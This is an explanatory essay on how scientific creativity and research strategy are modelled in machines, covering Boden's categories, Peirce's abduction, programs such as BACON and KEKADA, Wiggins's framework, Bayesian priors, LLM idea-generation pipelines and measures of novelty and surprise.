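# Scientific creativity and strategic reasoning in machines: how they are modelled, what has been shown, and what research is still needed

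## What a new scientific idea is, and where strategy comes in

Scientific creativity is the ability to produce ideas about the world that are new, worth having and not obvious from what people already knew. Strategic reasoning is the ability to choose a sequence of actions toward a distant goal with limited resources, allowing for how the world and other agents will respond. Research needs both. A chemist who meets an odd measurement has to think of a possible explanation, then decide whether it is worth the next six months of her time.

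Computer scientists have hoped to mechanise creativity for as long as artificial intelligence (AI) has had a name. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) points out that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth Summer School, often considered the birth of AI, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. Whether anyone has succeeded depends partly on what those words mean.

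### The standard definition of creativity

Psychologists often study creativity without defining it. When they do define it, they mostly require a creative product to be new and to be useful or valuable in some way. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, describes this as by far the most common formula, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports that psychologists call it the standard definition. Novelty alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be new.

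In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) survey ways of getting research ideas out of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They count an idea as valuable when it is correct, plausible, feasible or useful within its field. By that definition, a hypothesis can be valuable even if it turns out to be false, because researchers learn something from a good test whatever the result. It can also take a long time for scientists to recognise an idea's value. Colleagues reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, so a poll of them would have misjudged his idea.

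Simonton wants a third condition because, he argues, "novelty" conflates originality with surprise. He borrows the condition from the US Patent Office, which requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious. Suppose a technician measures the melting point of a compound for the first time. The result is new and may be useful, but every chemist knew how to get it, and few people would call it creative. Patent examiners consider whether an invention would be obvious to someone skilled in the field, and Boden mentions a computer program of the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip won a patent on those terms. Boden includes surprise in her own definition in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. Some of the writers discussed in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) do the same with artificial scientists in mind, and computer scientists have proposed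 several ways to measure novelty and surprise.

Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. Newton and Leibniz each worked out the calculus without copying the other, so even the one who came second had a P-creative idea. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but many P-creative ideas are not new to history. Research on how minds produce ideas should study P-creativity, while a funding agency cares about H-creativity because a rediscovery adds little to what is already known.

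This distinction is harder to apply to machines. Some early programs rediscovered scientific laws that people had found centuries before, which is P-creativity at best, and only if the programmers had not supplied the answer. An LLM is trained on a large part of what people have written, so a good idea in its output may be copied from that text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner holds that Newton's calculus is creative precisely because he did not copy it. For an LLM, the most useful check on copying is its knowledge cut-off, the date after which nothing is included in its training text. If people first published a result after that date, the model cannot have learned it from that publication.

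### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden sorts creative ideas by how people arrive at them.

**Combination** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. When William Harvey described the heart as a pump, people already knew about hearts and pumps, but the link was new. Most scientific analogies are combinations.

**Exploration** takes place inside a conceptual space, which is all the ideas that a given set of concepts and rules can express. The explorer finds an idea that the rules already permitted but nobody had noticed. For example, once chemists accepted that carbon atoms could form a ring, they spent many years working out the chemistry of aromatic compounds such as benzene.

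**Transformation** changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas they could not have expressed before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, which meant benzene could not be a ring. August Kekulé dropped that rule and proposed a closed ring, creating the space that aromatic chemists then explored.

In Boden's account, each kind of new idea surprises people in a different way. A combination is surprising because it was unlikely, like an outsider winning a race. An exploratory find surprises people who thought they knew the space but had missed something in it. A transformation looks impossible until someone explains which rule it has dropped.

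Boden concedes that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred. Any change of rule, however small, permits something that the old rule excluded, so somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins goes further and describes transformation as a kind of exploration, a search through possible rules instead of possible ideas. Boden replies that only transformation changes the starting rules. If Wiggins is right, a program that searches well could in principle transform a space too, provided that it can write down alternative rules and tell good ones from bad.

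Transformation is rare, though it gets most of the attention. Boden thinks that exploration makes up the vast majority of the work of even historically creative scientists, including Crick and Watson. A machine that could only explore might therefore do a large share of ordinary science.

She also thought, in 2009, that combination was the hardest of the three for a computer. Producing combinations is trivial, but discarding the dull ones takes a huge store of knowledge about the world, which no program then had. LLMs have changed that. In their survey, Shahhosseini and colleagues expect combination from methods that give a model extra literature, and exploration from methods that search through many candidate ideas. They describe transformation as still elusive. They say these labels describe what each method should tend to produce, so the survey gives little direct evidence about what any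 system can do.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Boden's scheme classifies new ideas. Logicians approach the same territory by classifying inferences. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word "abduction", illustrated three kinds of inference with a bag of beans:

| Inference | What you know | What you conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans come from this bag. | These beans are white. |
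| Induction | These beans come from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans come from this bag. |

A deductive conclusion is certain if the premises are true, but it adds nothing they did not already contain. Induction extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. Abduction is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. It is the riskiest of the three, because the fact might have a different explanation, but it is also the only one that regularly leads to things of a different kind from those observed. In Peirce's example, fossil fish are found far inland, and we explain them by supposing that the sea once covered the land.

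Peirce claimed that abduction was the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his general form of abduction: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that abduction cannot be the source of a new idea. The hypothesis A already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. He also rejected the view that abduction is a filter that picks out hypotheses worth testing, because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact and the filter would let them all through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that accounting for a fact is easier than explaining it satisfactorily, so a stricter filter might pass only a handful. This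 reply defends abduction as a way of choosing hypotheses but does not answer Frankfurt's first objection. Tomis Kapitan concludes in The Commens Encyclopedia, a reference work on Peirce, that choosing a hypothesis is a form of practical reasoning and that producing one is not inference at all.

Philosophers now generally use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, which is part of assessing existing theories. Peirce's older sense, forming hypotheses, is the one relevant to creativity, and computer scientists have built formal versions of it.

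### Answering a question and posing one

Kekulé started with a question about the structure of benzene, and much machine work also starts with a question already set. Krenn and Champion describe programs that have designed quantum-physics experiments no human physicist could find, including, in 2017, a new way to produce entangled photons. The physicists already knew what they wanted the apparatus to do, and the programs found a design that did it.

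Problem posing means deciding which question to ask, and it is a separate skill from answering one. A question set by someone else usually comes with a goal and a standard of success. A researcher who poses a question has to notice that something in current knowledge is missing or does not fit, and must often work out what an answer would look like. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) argues that a machine is genuinely creative only if it identifies the conflict that calls for a new idea, whereas most current systems respond to a prompt. This is one author's framework, and it is stricter than the standard definition, under which an answer to someone else's question can be fully creative, as Kekulé's was.

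### Strategy in research

Posing a question is partly a strategic act, because a scientist who takes up one question leaves others alone. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, Peirce (1901) observed that several able people can spend their whole working lives disproving a single hypothesis, while the number of hypotheses that might be true is sometimes infinite. Testing in random order would be hopeless on the figures he guessed at elsewhere: about fifty years for the world's mathematical physicists to test each theory of molecules, and perhaps trillions of theories to choose from.

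Strategic reasoning enters research at several points.

- *Which question.* In Peirce's *Economy of Research* a scientist has a fund of energy, time and money and must decide how much each investigation gets. Knowledge that makes other knowledge cheaper to obtain is worth more.
- *Which experiment.* *On “The Economy of Research”* (2018) describes the estimate that this takes: the expected benefits of a line of work against its expected costs, including the cost of testing to the standard that other scientists will accept.
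- *When to give up.* Peirce noted that the value of more precise information rises ever more slowly while its cost keeps rising, so at some point the next decimal place is a bad purchase. He also saw that the scientific community can wait five centuries for a verdict on a hypothesis, whereas the individual investigator has to decide by tomorrow morning whether to work on it.
- *What rivals will do.* If five larger laboratories are chasing the same result, a small one may do better with a question that they have overlooked. Krenn and Champion mention competition as one of the things that drive scientists, especially near an expected breakthrough, and they leave open how anyone would recreate it among artificial ones.

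Researchers call skill at judging in advance which questions and ideas will repay the work "research taste".

In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup separates generating a hypothesis, deciding to pursue it and accepting it as true. He argues that the same standard should govern generation and pursuit, namely whether the hypothesis is worth pursuing. If he is right, the "value" in the standard definition of creativity is largely strategic for a hypothesis, because it depends on what a test would cost and what else the laboratory could do with the money.

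Generating ideas is impractical without a way to select which ones to test. A program that knows 1,000 concepts can form 499,500 pairs, and a laboratory that tested one pair a day would need almost 1,370 years to test them all, even though pairs are the simplest combinations. Selection also fails if the right idea is not among the candidates. A chemist with perfect judgement who ranked every open-chain structure for benzene would still have chosen a wrong one, because benzene is a ring.

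The chance of finding the right hypothesis is the chance that it is among the candidates, multiplied by the chance that, if it is, someone tests it before the money runs out. Generating ten times as many candidates raises the first chance, but on a fixed budget it lowers the second unless scientists also get better at choosing which ones to test. So a machine that produces ideas faster than any person does not automatically speed up science.

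### The kinds of AI system

An LLM is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then to follow instructions. It can propose a hypothesis in seconds. Without outside sources, it can use only information from its training text, so developers often let it search current literature.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It can try an approach, detect that the approach has failed and start again, which helps most on problems that take many steps.

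An AI scientist is a system that carries out several stages of research itself, from forming a hypothesis to analysing the results, whether or not it does them well. It typically consists of one or more language models and software that lets them search papers, run code or, in some cases, operate laboratory equipment.

A verifier is a procedure, such as a proof checker or a scoring program, that reliably checks whether a proposed solution is right. A system with a verifier can produce thousands of attempts and keep the ones that pass, so it may find a solution even if most of its guesses are wrong. Mathematics has many verifiers, but most of experimental science has nothing as quick, because the only real check is the experiment.

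Some of the best-known machine results did not come from these language systems. AlphaFold, for example, is a specialised program for one well-defined problem, predicting protein structure. Two of its makers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

### Why people dispute machine discoveries

A verifier can establish that a theorem is correct, but not that it matters. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicts long disputes because correct new results are fairly easy to produce, interesting ones are hard, and what a field finds interesting depends partly on fashion and a sense of beauty. Novelty is also hard to judge. Krenn and Champion note that a discovery can look obvious in hindsight even though everyone overlooked it for years, so two experts may read the same output and disagree about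 whether it was already implicit in the literature.

When a researcher has spent weeks passing an idea back and forth with an LLM, neither she nor anyone else can easily say who deserves credit for it. In the photon case, Krenn's program found a working design, but physicists usually need weeks to understand why such a design works. People who think a discovery is a result will credit the program, while those who think it requires understanding may date the discovery to the day the physicists understood the design. RAND leans toward the second view and reserves its highest standard for a new conceptual idea that people can grasp and build on.

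Other disputes concern the process. Many philosophers hold that only an agent can be creative, so a new and beautiful snowflake does not count, because nobody made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Berys Gaut's further condition that a creator cannot follow an exact plan that fixes the outcome in advance. This need not rule out computer programs, because the condition is meant to exclude creators who foresee the result, and programmers regularly fail to foresee what their programs will do. Boden cites the painter Harold Cohen, who called himself a first-class colourist and his drawing program AARON a world-class one.

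Better records would settle some of these arguments. A log of the prompts shows how much the researcher contributed, and a search of earlier papers shows whether the idea was already in print. But people who agree on everything in the records can still argue about agency, because they disagree about what a discoverer has to be and therefore about whether the machine discovered anything.

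## Models of how hypotheses are generated

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to write down the steps that lead to a hypothesis so that a computer can carry them out. Some treat discovery as a search, some as logical inference and some as a change in probabilities. All of these models need people to supply something at the start, and what they supply limits the hypotheses the model can generate.

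### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that scientists make discoveries much as people solve puzzles. They start from what they have, apply operations that might bring them closer to a solution, and stop when they find one. There are far too many sequences of operations to try them all, so they rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often work.

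From 1978, Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues put this idea into BACON, a series of programs that search tables of numbers for laws. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules:

- If X increases as Y increases, define the ratio X/Y and examine its values.
- If X increases as Y decreases, define the product XY and examine its values.
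- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

BACON treats each quantity it defines like a measured one, so it can form products of ratios and ratios of products. This is how it finds Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. In the table below, D is the distance in astronomical units (the Earth's distance is 1) and P is the orbital period in years.

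| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

1. D and P increase together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P.
2. D/P decreases as D increases, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P.
3. D²/P increases as D/P decreases, so BACON multiplies these two and gets D³/P².
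4. The values of D³/P² differ by less than 0.4%, so BACON proposes that D³/P² is the same for every planet.

None of these steps uses any knowledge of astronomy. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that a later version of the program also found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) thinks these rediscoveries matter less than the demonstration that part of forming a law can be broken down into explicit operations.

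People did much of the work before the program started, choosing distance and period from everything astronomers had recorded about the planets and supplying clean numbers. Heeffer reports in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the first version of BACON received distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which its programmers had made up to fit the law exactly.

Heeffer points out that other formulas fit those three points, including P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 3/5. BACON did not find this one because its rules led it to products and ratios. For the real planets, this formula predicts Jupiter's year to within about 1% but gives Mercury a negative year. Whether by luck or good judgement, the programmers had built in a preference for the sort of formula that physicists often need, which the data alone could not have supplied.

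Heeffer also doubts that Kepler worked like BACON. Kepler spent seventeen years on Tycho Brahe's observations. He thought of the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a mistake in his calculations, and came back to it on 15 May. He believed that God had designed the universe on geometrical and musical principles, so he tended to start from a proportion and check it against the observations. Heeffer concedes that nobody knows exactly how Kepler reached this law.

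*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people received the distances and periods without being told what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law, using heuristics similar to BACON's. So people can search this way when they are given the right two variables, but Kepler had to work out which variables to compare.

Very clean data can mislead. Ptolemy's table of how light bends on entering water fits a simple quadratic formula perfectly. According to Heeffer, this is because the table was partly calculated, with each increase half a degree smaller than the one before. A program that fitted a law to the table would have found a simple but incorrect law of refraction.

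### New quantities and new experiments

BACON.4 can introduce new variables as well as relate the ones it receives. Suppose it mixes pairs of liquids at different temperatures and records the final temperature. "Water" and "alcohol" are names, so they cannot go into a formula. The program therefore gives each liquid a number that makes the formula fit the results. At first this is circular, because the numbers are derived from the results they fit. But if the same numbers still work when the program changes the pairings, they have predictive content. Physicists call this quantity specific heat, and on BACON's scale it is 1.0 for water and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. This is the closest BACON comes to inventing a concept, although its programmers had decided beforehand that unexplained differences between substances should become numbers.

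BACON is much weaker at choosing experiments. It runs every combination of the values the user suggests, regardless of earlier results. Its successor FAHRENHEIT looks for the limits of a law. It tries larger and larger values until the law fails, then repeatedly halves the interval to narrow down the point of failure.

KEKADA, a program that Simon helped to build in the 1980s, chooses experiments in response to surprises. It models how Hans Krebs discovered the urea cycle in 1932. Krebs was surprised to find that a substance called ornithine increased urea production. He tried chemical derivatives of ornithine, which did not have the same effect, and refocused his research on what ornithine was doing. KEKADA similarly makes an unexpected result its next problem, proposes explanations and runs experiments to test them. Its builders compared its behaviour with Krebs's laboratory notebooks and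 with interviews. But a program can detect a surprise only if it already has expectations, and KEKADA's builders wrote its heuristics knowing what Krebs had discovered.

Symbolic regression, the modern descendant of BACON, searches for both the form of an equation and its constants. A typical program starts with many random formulas, keeps those that fit the data well without being too long, and alters or combines them to make the next batch. The user supplies the variables, the permitted operations (such as addition, multiplication and sine) and the penalty for length. Researchers have also added automated logical reasoning, so that a formula must agree with background theory as well as with the data. Such programs have recovered Kepler's third law and Einstein's formula for time dilation from only a few data points. The theory rules out many formulas that the data would allow, but the user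 must supply it along with the other inputs.

### Abduction as a procedure

An equation can describe a pattern without explaining it. BACON can find the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, by taking products and ratios of measurements. The kinetic theory of gases explains the law by supposing that a gas consists of tiny colliding particles. Products and ratios of the measurements cannot introduce the idea of particles, so reaching that hypothesis takes abduction.

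Abductive logic programming turns abduction into a procedure. A programmer supplies a theory T in the form of if-then rules, a list A of statements that the program may assume without proof, and a set of constraints that no explanation may break. Given an observation O, the program looks for assumptions from A that, together with T, imply O and satisfy the constraints.

Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Computational Systems*, use the example of someone who comes home to find a broken window and belongings scattered around. Suppose a program has two rules, that a burglary produces this scene and that a storm does. The program works backwards from the scene and finds both explanations. If it also has a weather report of a calm day and a constraint that calm days have no storms, it rules out the storm. It cannot suggest that a bear got in unless a programmer has included bears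 as a possible cause. Sood and colleagues report that the method works for diagnosis but struggles outside closed, well-defined domains.

Inductive logic programming looks for general rules instead of particular facts. It starts with background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for a set of rules that, combined with the background knowledge, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For example, given facts about who is whose parent and some pairs labelled as grandparent and grandchild, it can find the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Z.

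These rules can describe how things are connected, which is useful in chemistry because a molecule's behaviour depends on how its groups of atoms are arranged. King recalls that he and his colleagues used the method in 1992 to learn how variants of the antibiotic trimethoprim bind to an enzyme. Logical hypotheses later guided a robot laboratory that studied yeast.

Some of these programs can add terms to their own vocabulary. A program that has only "mother" and "father" needs four rules to cover all grandparents, one for each combination. It needs fewer rules if it introduces a relation that covers both mothers and fathers, which people call "parent". The new term may also make later rules easier to find, but in this case it expresses nothing that the old terms could not.

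Researchers who study abduction separate choosing among candidate explanations, known as the cut-down problem, from producing the candidates, the fill-up problem. Computers have made much more progress on choosing. On a test of picking the better of two explanations for an everyday event, an early language model scored 68.9% and people scored 91.4%. Sood and colleagues got 86.2% from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model released in 2024, but warn that it may have seen the test questions in training. They also searched the 2010–2024 proceedings of the main conference on computational creativity and found only six systems that used abduction or encouraged it in their users. They judged that none of the six adequately handled the creation of hypotheses.

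This is a practical form of Frankfurt's objection to Peirce, that the explanation is already on the list before the inference begins. Krebs's example suggests a partial way around it. Sood and colleagues note that he had no clear mechanism in mind when he began to follow up the ornithine effect, and that a rough idea was enough to guide his work. A program might likewise start with a vague assumption, such as "ornithine takes part in some cycle", and use experiments to fill in the details, but it would still need the idea of a cycle.

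### Wiggins's framework

The programs described so far mostly explore a space that people have laid out for them. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to state exactly what it would take to change the space. His framework has four main parts:

- *U* is the universe of all possible ideas, including incomplete ones.
- *R* is the set of rules that picks out the current conceptual space, C, from U.
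- *T* is the creator's method of getting from ideas already considered to new ones.
- *E* is the set of rules for judging how good an idea is.

For benzene, U contains every structure anyone could propose. R allows only open chains of carbon atoms, and these make up C. T is how a particular chemist arrives at the next structure to try, and E measures how well a structure accounts for the chemical data. Kekulé's ring was in U but outside C. Wiggins points out that Kekulé changed R but not E, because chemists already wanted a structure that explained the data.

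Boden had not clearly separated the rules (R) from the technique for working within them (T). An expert organist and a struggling student may follow the same rules for harmonising a chorale in the style of Bach, but the organist has a better technique and finds good harmonies that the student misses. If the student adopts a better technique, only T changes. Someone who hears only the improved chorale may be unable to tell whether the student has changed the technique or the rules.

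Wiggins also describes situations that might prompt a change of rules. If no idea in C scores well under E, then R needs to change. If T produces an idea outside C that scores well under E, that is a reason to extend R to include it. The first situation is hard to recognise in practice. A chemist who has tried fifty chains without finding one that fits cannot be sure whether chains are wrong or the right chain has not been tried yet.

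To model the change itself, Wiggins has the creator write R and T in a language, L, so that a program can search through rule sets. A second system, one level up, has L as its universe. It has its own rules for what counts as a proper rule set, its own way of moving from one rule set to another, and its own evaluation. It accepts a new rule set if the ordinary search, run under that rule set, finds something new that scores well under E.

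For benzene, the upper system would start from the rule that carbon atoms form open chains and try alternatives, such as allowing carbon five bonds instead of four or allowing a chain to close on itself. For each alternative, the lower system would generate structures and compare them with the data. Structures with a closed chain would fit, so the upper system would keep the rule that allows them. Wiggins counts transformation as exploration because changing the rules and generating structures involve the same kind of search.

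Ritchie, in *A closer look at creativity as search*, found that Wiggins's upper level could grade possible systems but did not define which one results from a transformation. Ritchie defines a transformation of a system as any system that the upper-level search can reach from it and that has a different standard for acceptable ideas. The two standards need only differ over a single idea, though Ritchie suggests that people who think of transformation as radical may want to demand more.

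On this account, transforming requires no special mental operation that exploring does not, but the two differ in practice. Transforming can take far more computation, since a program that considers 1,000 rule sets and tests 1,000 structures under each has to run a million tests. The creator must also have some representation of its own rules. If a program has the chain rule built into the code that draws molecules, it cannot search for a replacement. Wiggins describes having such a representation as being in some sense aware of the rules, and he calls it serendipity when a creator breaks one by accident.

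Importance does not depend on the level either. A change to the rules R may admit only one dull idea, while a search of the existing space C may find something that people have missed for generations. Wiggins therefore rejects Boden's view that transformation is always the greater achievement. His argument holds as long as people judge creativity by its products.

The framework does not say where the language L comes from. The upper level can find only rules that can be written in L. Adding a third level to search for better languages would not solve this, because that level would need a language too. According to King, it is still unresolved how a machine could transform its own language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

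### Hypotheses with zero probability

The same limit appears in probability theory, where it takes one line to prove. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis h, written p(h), and updates it after seeing data d:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

If p(h) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the data are. A chemist who gives a prior probability of zero to the hypothesis that benzene is a ring will never come to believe it, however strong the evidence.

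However, a scientist can give a hypothesis on the list a very small prior and still learn that it is true. Suppose the chemist gives the ring a probability of 0.001, and an experiment then produces a result that is 90 times as likely if benzene is a ring as if it is a chain. The probability of the ring rises to about 8%. A second, independent experiment of the same strength raises it to 89%.

Most new ideas were not on anyone's list of hypotheses. The chemist could set aside some probability for "none of the above", but that option makes no predictions, so she cannot calculate how well it fits the data. If every hypothesis on her list predicts the data badly, she can conclude that the list is inadequate, but she does not learn what to add.

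Program induction deals with this by defining the hypotheses with a language instead of a list. Each hypothesis is a small computer program that could have generated the data, and shorter programs get higher priors. A common choice gives a program of n bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, which is never zero. If the language can express only polynomials, the learner still cannot represent the exact sine function until someone adds it. But if the language can describe any computation, every computable hypothesis has a positive prior from the start.

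That removes the zero but leaves an enormous search. Suppose the right program is 40 bits long, which makes it one of about a trillion programs of that length. If the learner has a new concept, stored as a named piece of code, that shortens the right program to 25 bits, there are only about 34 million programs of that length to search. The concept can therefore make a hopeless search easy, although the learner could in principle have found an equivalent program without it. The difference between exploring and transforming is then largely a difference in how much search is needed. Some systems acquire such concepts by saving pieces of code that recur in their successful programs, but they must solve some problems before they have any successful programs to take pieces from.

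Bayesian models can also represent beliefs that change the probability of other beliefs. The belief that organic molecules are chains made every ring structure improbable, both for benzene and for compounds that nobody had yet studied. A two-level model puts such general beliefs at the top and particular structures below them. When evidence about benzene weakens the general belief, ring structures become more probable for other compounds too. This comes close to what Boden means by transformation, because one revision opens up a whole class of hypotheses. But Bayes' rule applies at the top level too. If a chemist gives the general belief a probability of exactly 1, the alternatives have a probability of zero, and no experiment can raise it.

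### How language models produce ideas

A language model gives some probability to every sequence of words, so it could produce any hypothesis that people can put into words. But it gives higher probability to phrases and ideas that resemble its training text, and an unusual hypothesis may be so improbable that it would not appear in a million attempts. Somebody also has to work out what a sentence predicts before it counts as a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense.

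Developers therefore add steps that push the model towards less obvious ideas and then remove the bad ones. These steps correspond fairly closely to the older accounts.

| Step | What the system does | Counterpart in the older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds a paper, fact or mechanism that might help with the question | Adds material for abduction to work with |
| Combine | Asks the model to join the new material to the question | BACON's products and ratios of existing terms |
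| Mutate | Alters an existing idea to get a similar one | A step of T inside the current space |
| Criticise | Scores ideas, and rejects or revises the weak ones | E, and the cut-down problem |
| Change a rule | Drops or replaces an assumption | Search over R |

People were generating hypotheses by retrieving and combining existing knowledge before language models existed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson read separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication connected fish oil with the syndrome directly, but Swanson saw that blood viscosity linked them. MOOSE-Chem, a system for chemistry, similarly retrieves possible inspirations and then has a language model combine them into hypotheses.

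The material the system retrieves affects how far the model's ideas can depart from the original question. A search for similar papers tends to return work on closely related topics. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe an alternative in which the system follows links through a graph of concepts and papers, which can lead it into another field. In one comparison they cite, a graph-based system scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 3.21 for an earlier system that followed chains of ideas and 2.44 for a plain language model. They also cite evidence that better retrieval often makes the output less varied, because models rely too heavily on the passages they receive.

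*Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) has a separate procedure for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity. In the combining procedure, the model looks for an analogous problem in a distant field, extracts the mechanism that solves it and applies that mechanism to the original question. In the exploring procedure, it starts from an existing solution and searches for similar ones without changing the rules. In the transforming procedure, it divides the conditions of the problem into requirements it must keep and assumptions it may change, then proposes new assumptions and solves the problem under those.

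The study compared seven methods, three of them its own, on 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses, using a small open model called Qwen3-14B. The exploring procedure ranked first, winning 32.7% of its pairwise comparisons, against 25.5% for the next-best method. On two more open-ended design problems, managing traffic on a one-lane bridge and setting electricity prices, the transforming procedure did best with the older model GPT-4o. A small language model judged the scientific tasks, and each method had only ten attempts at each design problem, so the rankings may not carry over to current systems.

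The combining procedure often found a useful analogy, but the model then dropped the mechanism when it wrote the final hypothesis. In the transforming procedure, the model sometimes made a worthwhile change to the assumptions but did not carry its consequences through. Results improved substantially when Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani made the model keep the mechanism or reason explicitly about what the new assumptions implied. A language model can easily propose a different rule, but much of the difficulty is in working out what else would then have to be true.

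In the criticism step, a model that judges its own ideas may approve one for the same mistaken reason that led it to propose it. Shahhosseini and colleagues note that searching through more candidates gives correct results only if the evaluation is strong. In fields without a quick verifier, the critic can usually check an idea only against other text.

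## Measures of novelty, surprise and interest

A program that proposes and criticises its own ideas needs a score to decide which ones to keep. If the score measured only correctness, a program could earn full marks by repeating a textbook. Researchers have therefore tried to measure novelty, surprise and interest. Each measure captures part of what scientists mean by the word, but also gives high scores to some worthless ideas.

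### Distance from known work

One way to measure novelty is to calculate how far an idea lies from everything people already know. This requires a space in which ideas have positions. Neural networks can supply one by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If v(x) is the embedding of a new idea x, its novelty is the distance to the nearest known idea k:

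novelty(x) = minₖ distance(v(x), v(k))

Distance between text embeddings can be a poor measure of scientific novelty. "Benzene is an open chain of carbon atoms" and "benzene is a closed ring of carbon atoms" will probably have similar embeddings because they share a topic and most of their words, yet Kekulé's proposal of the ring was an important advance. A meaningless string of technical terms may lie far from every published paper.

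In a knowledge graph, the nodes are concepts and the links show which concepts the literature already connects. Some programs count an idea as new if it joins two unlinked concepts, while others measure novelty by the number of steps between the concepts. The two methods can disagree. Swanson's idea about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was new by the first method but barely new by the second, because the concepts were two steps apart, the shortest possible distance between unlinked concepts. Most missing links, such as the one between fish oil and bicycle brakes, are missing because the concepts are unrelated. Krenn and Champion think that measures of this kind capture only a small aspect of novelty in science.

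### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Two other measures use probabilities instead of distances. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation x was under the observer's current model:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation d changes the observer's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the posterior to the prior:

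Bayesian surprise = Σₕ p(h | d) × log₂ [p(h | d) / p(h)]

The sum runs over all the hypotheses h. It is zero if the observation leaves every belief as it was, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads.

1. The probability of heads was ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, so the surprisal is −log₂ ¾ = 0.42 bits.
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is fair falls from ½ to ⅓, and the probability that it is two-headed rises from ½ to ⅔.
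3. The Bayesian surprise is ⅓ × log₂ ⅔ + ⅔ × log₂ 4⁄3 = 0.08 bits.

The 0.33-bit difference between the two figures comes from chance, since the coin may still be fair and a fair coin could have landed tails. Tails would have given 2 bits of surprisal and 1 bit of Bayesian surprise, because it would have ruled out the two-headed coin.

Surprisal can be much larger than Bayesian surprise. If an observer knows that a source produces random bits, any particular string of 20 bits has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰ and a surprisal of 20 bits. Its Bayesian surprise is zero, because the observer learns nothing about the source. A program that selected for high surprisal would therefore collect noise.

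| Observation | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin lands heads | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| The coin lands tails | 2 | 1 |
| 20 bits from a source known to be random | 20 | 0 |
| The first 20 binary digits of π, from a source that had 1 chance in 1,000 of printing π | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The last row shows how much Bayesian surprise depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. An observer who is certain that the source is random gives π a prior of zero and learns nothing from the digits, while an observer who gives π some prior probability becomes almost sure that the source is π.

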